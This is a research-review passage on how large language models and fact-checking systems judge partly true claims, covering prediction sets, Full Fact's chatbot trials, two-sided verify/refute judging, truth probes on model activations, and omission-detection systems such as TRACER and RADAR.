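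The guarantee also fails if new claims differ from the calibration claims. PolitiFact's definition of half-true has changed since 2007, and so have the topics and the kinds of posts it checks, so a threshold computed from old claims might give less than 90% coverage on next year's. The guarantee would also fail for a different fact-checker, because the sets are calibrated to contain PolitiFact's rating. If PolitiFact was wrong about a claim, a set can count as a success without containing the correct label.

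### Human-checked answers from chatbots

Most people never see a probability or a prediction set, so they judge a chatbot's confidence by its wording. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing human-checked evidence on this in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated repeated answers to 22 of the questions. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The annotators scored accuracy, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether an answer communicates uncertainty.

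Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, and left out the caveats that would have made the answer accurate. Such an answer is much like a half-truth, because it is right for some readers and wrong for others, and readers can't tell this from its wording.

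This is evidence of misplaced confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration, because the criteria include no numerical confidence score or graded verdict to compare with a success rate. Twenty-two questions are also very few, even with many repetitions, because an error on one question can recur for weeks.

An earlier trial by Full Fact, reported in August 2026, shows how a wrong answer can sound well supported. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally phrased questions about claims just before publishing their own fact-checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT placed it in Tel Aviv and named the Israeli outlet, date and street of the supposed original. A reader would reasonably take that much detail as a sign of certainty. OpenAI objected that the trial used its programming interface instead of the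 consumer app, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. The published results include the number of errors but not the number of correct answers, so they give no error rate either.

The charity Full Fact says in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that it will publish the results in full, which could still allow a rough test of calibration. A researcher could mark each answer as hedged or unhedged and compare how often the two kinds are wrong. If unhedged answers were wrong just as often as hedged ones, readers would have no reason to trust a chatbot more when it sounds sure.

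## Replacing half-true with separate questions

A label such as half-true can mean several things, even when a confidence score or prediction set shows how sure a judge is of it. Some researchers therefore replace the label with narrower questions. They ask a model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it, look for signs of missing knowledge in the model's internal activity, or check each part of the claim on its own. Others also ask whether the claim leaves out something important, which none of these methods checks.

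### Verify it, then try to refute it

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that keeps separate records of support for a statement and support for its denial. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues apply this idea to LLM judges in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026). One prompt asks the judge to end its answer with "verified" or "cannot verify", and another with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The judge answers each prompt three times, and the majority answer counts. Together, the two majority answers give four possible outcomes.

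| Can verify? | Can refute? | Outcome | A claim that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | "Waiting times fell", when all the records show a fall |
| No | Yes | False | "Waiting times fell", when all the records show a rise |
| Yes | Yes | Both | "Waiting times fell", when the hospital log shows a fall and a good survey shows a rise |
| No | No | Neither | "We make the fewest medication errors", when no other hospital publishes figures |

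After "both", a fact-checker should compare the log with the survey, whereas after "neither" the next step is to look for evidence.

None of the outcomes represents partial truth. The mayor's claim to have hired 100 nurses comes out as true even if 140 nurses left, because the judge can verify it and can't refute it. If only one half of the claim that the hospital hired 100 nurses and waiting times fell is true, the claim could come out as false or as both true and false, depending on whether the judge treats support for one half as verification.

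A verdict of "neither" doesn't always mean that evidence is missing. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a judge could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, on the grounds that the date is right for European exploration but doesn't account for indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. The judge had the relevant information, and the problem was what the claim left out.

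The May 2025 experiments used 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a general-knowledge test. Half of the answers were right and the rest were wrong. Three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones judged every pair. For comparison, they also answered a single true-or-false question about each pair. The two-sided judge abstained whenever the outcome was "both" or "neither", and its macro F1 excludes those pairs.

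| Test | Models | Macro F1, single question | Macro F1, two-sided | Pairs judged, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

Two-sided evaluation used about twice as many tokens (word fragments that models read and write) and took 2.6 to 3 times as long. On SimpleQA, the large models' average time per pair rose from 12 to 33 seconds.

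Whether the gain is worth the lost coverage depends on how harmful errors are. If macro F1 is close to accuracy, the large models judged about 43% of all SimpleQA pairs correctly and 15% wrongly with two questions, compared with 66% and 34% with one. Under the exam rule described earlier, the two-sided judge scores higher once the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than about 1.2 times the reward for a right one.

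The two-sided judge does seem to have abstained on the harder pairs. If the single-question judge was as accurate as the two-sided judge on the pairs that the two-sided judge decided, it was right on only about 55% of the others, barely better than chance. A simpler precaution, such as abstaining when repeated answers disagree, might have picked out the same pairs, but Allen and colleagues compared their method only with a judge that had to answer.

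The distinction between "both" and "neither" is much less reliable. With a short prompt, GPT-4o's outcome on SimpleQA was "both" for 6% of pairs and "neither" for 20%. With a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis, the figures were 56% and 0%. The longer prompt told the model not to look for faults when verifying and to build a case against the answer when refuting, so a model that followed both instructions could easily contradict itself. The wording of the prompt must explain much of the change in GPT-4o, although Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a sign of contradictory knowledge.

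Results also varied between models given the same questions and longer prompt. The two GPT models averaged 59% "both" and almost no "neither", while the two Claude models averaged 20% "both" and 30% "neither". Every answer in the test was either right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether "both" identifies claims with conflicting evidence.

A verdict of "both" is easier to interpret when the support and the refutation come from separate sources. Allen and colleagues built a small database of drug facts with some deliberate errors, such as a rule that Valium-type sedatives are not addictive. A program derived 712 statements from the rules, and GPT-4o checked each one. The system found 92 conflicts between the database and the model, including 25 statements that particular opioids were not addictive. A pharmacist could trace each conflict to a specific rule. The checks took six calls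 to the model per statement, or 4,272 in total.

### A third signal inside the model

A model's written answers depend heavily on the prompt, so some researchers look instead at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. Many earlier probes placed statements on a single line from false to true, with no separate category for statements the model knows nothing about.

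Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class, "neither", to true and false. They call a statement true if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and neither if both lack support. "Neither" resembles the "cannot verify, cannot refute" outcome, not partial truth.

To train and test their probe, they assembled about 22,700 short statements, roughly half of them negated.

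| Topic | Statements | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 7,252 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Uses of medicines | 6,903 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
| Meanings of words | 8,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

The names in the "neither" statements are invented. Researchers rarely know exactly what text a model was trained on, but it is very unlikely to have learned the location of an invented place such as Staakess.

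Earlier probes mostly read the activations at the end of a sentence. The new method, called sAwMIL, searches the whole sentence for the signal:

1. For each class, it trains a classifier that treats a statement as a bag of tokens, at least one of which should carry that class's signal.
2. It finds the tokens with the strongest signal, looking only in the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
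3. It trains a second classifier on the individual tokens, using those results as labels.
4. It converts the scores of the true, false and neither classifiers into three probabilities, then uses conformal prediction to build prediction sets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It sorted statements more accurately than the true/false probes did, even on topics it had not been trained on. The true/false probes often classed statements about invented things as confidently true or false, even though the researchers had added a "neither" option. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to overuse one label. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

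An ordinary classifier trained on the same three classes did about as well as sAwMIL on the last token alone, but worse on whole sentences and new topics. Much of sAwMIL's advantage over the older probes may therefore come from training on examples of "neither", which those probes did not have.

The probe's directions for true and false were almost fully separate rather than opposite. They scored 1.93 on a measure where 1 means that both lie on one line and 2 means that they are fully separate. This is a problem for the hidden-score model described earlier, in which a claim with strong evidence on both sides and a claim with no evidence can get the same score.

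A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers shifted the models' activations along the "true" direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of a correct ending than of a random one. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL, compared with 0.16 for one older probe and 0.41 for another. They tested only the "true" direction, so it is unknown whether the models use the "neither" signal when they answer.

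The invented names also make it possible that the probe learned to recognise unfamiliar words instead of a lack of support. A statement about Staakess has both unfamiliar words and no support, but the mayor's claim about medication errors lacks evidence even though every word in it is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their "neither" statements need checking against more natural cases, including ambiguous facts and facts that depend on context.

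The datasets contain no half-truths, because each statement links only two things, such as a city and a country. A model with information that the hospital had hired 100 nurses and that waiting times had risen would have ample evidence to judge each half of the mayor's combined claim, so "neither" would be the wrong label for it.

People also use "neither" when they know all the facts. If half of a hospital's wards are full, "the wards are full" and "the wards are not full" both sound wrong. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests whether models answer "neither" to such sentences. In four versions of the test, a small DeepSeek model answered "neither" to both sentences in at most 6% of cases, and in one version it called both false in 78% of cases. A probe trained on invented cities might not detect this kind of "neither".

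### Checking the parts

Splitting a claim into parts deals with partial truth directly, but not with misleading omissions, as two of the mayor's boasts show.

| Claim | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The hospital hired 100 nurses last year and waiting times fell." (Waits rose.) | It hired 100 nurses last year: true. Waiting times fell: false. | Partly true, and the reader can see which part is wrong |
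| "The hospital hired 100 nurses last year." (140 left.) | It hired nurses: true. The number was 100: true. It happened last year: true. | True, although the claim misleads |

No finer division would rescue the second check, because the fact about departures isn't in the sentence.

Splitting also creates more chances for error. If a judge checks each part correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every part of a three-part claim right 73% of the time and every part of a five-part claim right 59% of the time. It will therefore wrongly reject at least one part of a completely true five-part claim 41% of the time. If the program answers half-true whenever some parts pass and others fail, many of its half-true verdicts will come from the judge's mistakes.

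Tang, Wang and Tung's *The Missing Parts* (2025) tested several systems that divide claims into smaller questions or tasks. Its test set contains 2,000 PolitiFact claims, 406 of them labelled half-true. ProgramFC, which turns a claim into a list of checking tasks, correctly identified only about 28 of the 406. QACheck, which asks a series of questions, identified about 221, but its published precision on half-true was 24%, which implies that it gave that verdict roughly 900 times. HiSS, the claim-splitting system from the RAWFC tests, identified about 154. A plain prompt to reason step by step, without any fixed way of splitting claims, identified 259. HiSS ran on an older model than the plain prompt, so splitting may not be the only reason for the difference.

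### Looking for what is missing

To catch an omission, a judge needs to work out what listeners will conclude from the claim and whether an unstated fact would change that conclusion. An early paper, *Beware of deception*, trained a system to detect half-truths among LIAR statements and edit them into accurate ones. Tang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, with 14,994 claims and labels showing which facts from PolitiFact's articles each claim leaves out. GPT-4o mini did most of this labelling and agreed with human judgement on 88% of 50 samples.

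Their system, TRACER, reconsiders another system's verdict. Applied to the mayor's boast about nurses, it would work roughly like this:

1. Sort the evidence into facts that the claim states and facts that it leaves out. The 140 departures are in the second group.
2. Infer the message that the claim is meant to convey, perhaps that the hospital is now better staffed.
3. List the assumptions behind this message, such as that fewer nurses left than joined.
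4. Ask whether the message becomes less likely if an assumption is false. If so, look for omitted facts that bear on that assumption.
5. Reassess the verdict in light of those facts. Here it should change from true to half-true.

One of the real test claims was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

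The table shows how TRACER changed the results of HiSS and the step-by-step prompt. The F1 scores are out of 100, and the last two columns cover only half-true claims.

| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Half-true F1 | Half-truths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 76.3% | 64.3 | 52.8 | 64% |
| With TRACER | 78.5% | 68.0 | 60.2 | 79% |
| HiSS | 78.3% | 59.4 | 44.4 | 38% |
| With TRACER | 81.9% | 65.7 | 60.5 | 67% |

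Always answering "false" would score 75% on this test set, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. TRACER substantially improved HiSS's results on half-true claims, with about 117 more labelled correctly. But HiSS's total of correct verdicts rose by only about 72, so it must have lost about 45 on true and false claims. Even with TRACER, 45% of its half-true verdicts were wrong.

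More questions did not always help. When the researchers gave HiSS only the inferred message, macro F1 rose from 59.4 to 64.7. Adding the list of assumptions without testing which ones mattered raised half-true F1 from 50.9 to 61.2, but macro F1 fell to 61.7 because the system flagged too many claims. Testing the assumptions raised macro F1 to 65.7.

Tang and colleagues define a half-truth as an accurate claim that leaves out something critical, and represent it in the benchmark by merging PolitiFact's "half true" and "mostly true" ratings. But some claims that PolitiFact rates "half true" contain errors, so a better half-true score may partly reflect better detection of ordinary mistakes. Some claims that PolitiFact rates "mostly false" also mislead by omission, but the benchmark counts them as false.

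TRACER also received evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, without the paragraphs that explain the rating. PolitiFact's reporters had already found the missing facts, which is often the hardest step. A judge checking a new boast by the mayor would first have to think to look up how many nurses left.

*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a follow-up system that works with evidence retrieved by a search program. One model acts as a politician who makes the best case for the claim, and another acts as a scientist who looks for gaps and selective framing. A third model then labels the claim true, half-true or false. On the PolitiFact-Hidden test set, RADAR with GPT-4o mini had a half-true F1 of 61.1 when given PolitiFact's evidence and 56.5 when given 20 retrieved passages. Its accuracy was 83.6% with PolitiFact's evidence but 77.7% with the retrieved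 passages, not far above the 75% for always answering "false". A version without the debate had a half-true F1 of 41.5 with retrieved passages.

The debaters' roles can matter as much as the debate. One test claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, a decade before the full-scale Russian invasion that readers might have in mind. The judge rated the claim true after an advocate and a critic argued over the same evidence, but half-true after the politician and the scientist did, because the timing was misleading.

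RADAR's results were weaker on half-true claims in AVeriTeC, which that dataset labels "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Its F1 on this label was only 23.8. Many of RADAR's mistakes on PolitiFact claims had little to do with omission. Of 50 mistakes the researchers examined, 28 came from failing to apply a limit stated in the claim, such as a date, a percentage or a particular group of people.

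### When an omission matters

A judge that searches for omissions will always find some, because no sentence includes everything. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares the omissions that its detection model found in real news and in misinformation. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected, while real news more often left out complexity. These results rely on the model's own classifications, but they suggest that a judge should consider what kind of fact is missing as well as whether one is.

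Debate can bias the judge against rating claims true. Tang and colleagues warn that RADAR's scientist may raise minor objections to a true claim and push the verdict to half-true. In a small test of 150 claims, adding a third debater cut the F1 score for true claims from 46.8 to 30.0, while the score for half-true hardly changed. The untrained moderator in DebateCV had a similar weakness.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims mislead by omission and the other 900 are true and fair. A detector that catches 80% of the misleading claims and wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones will flag 80 misleading claims and 90 fair ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. Its usefulness depends on how common misleading omissions are, and we can't learn how common they are in ordinary speech from the claims PolitiFact chooses to check.

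### Getting back to one verdict

Asking separate questions requires many more calls to the model. If a program splits a claim into four parts and asks three times whether each part can be verified and three times whether it can be refuted, it makes 24 calls before it looks for omissions. Stopping early can reduce the number of tokens used. With Llama 3 8B, RADAR used about 1,550 tokens per claim when it could end a debate early and 1,835 when it always held three rounds, with nearly the same accuracy. Even with early stopping, it used about twice as many tokens as FIRE, a system without debate that was much less accurate.

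Many readers will still want a single answer, but combining the separate answers into one can hide the differences between them. Allen and colleagues distinguish "both" from "neither" but merge them into a single abstention when they score the judge. Similarly, if a program labels every mixture of passed and failed parts half-true, the label doesn't show which part of the mayor's boast was wrong, even though the program identified it.

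A short verdict can include the reason if the labels are specific enough. The mayor's four boasts could receive "partly false: waiting times rose", "misleading: 140 nurses also left", "disputed: the hospital log and the patient survey disagree" and "unproven: other hospitals publish no figures". Another option is to correct the claim itself, as *Beware of deception* does: "The hospital hired 100 nurses last year, but 140 left." A reader could check that sentence without knowing how the judge defines half-true. The judge would still have to find the second number, and getting it wrong would introduce a new false claim.
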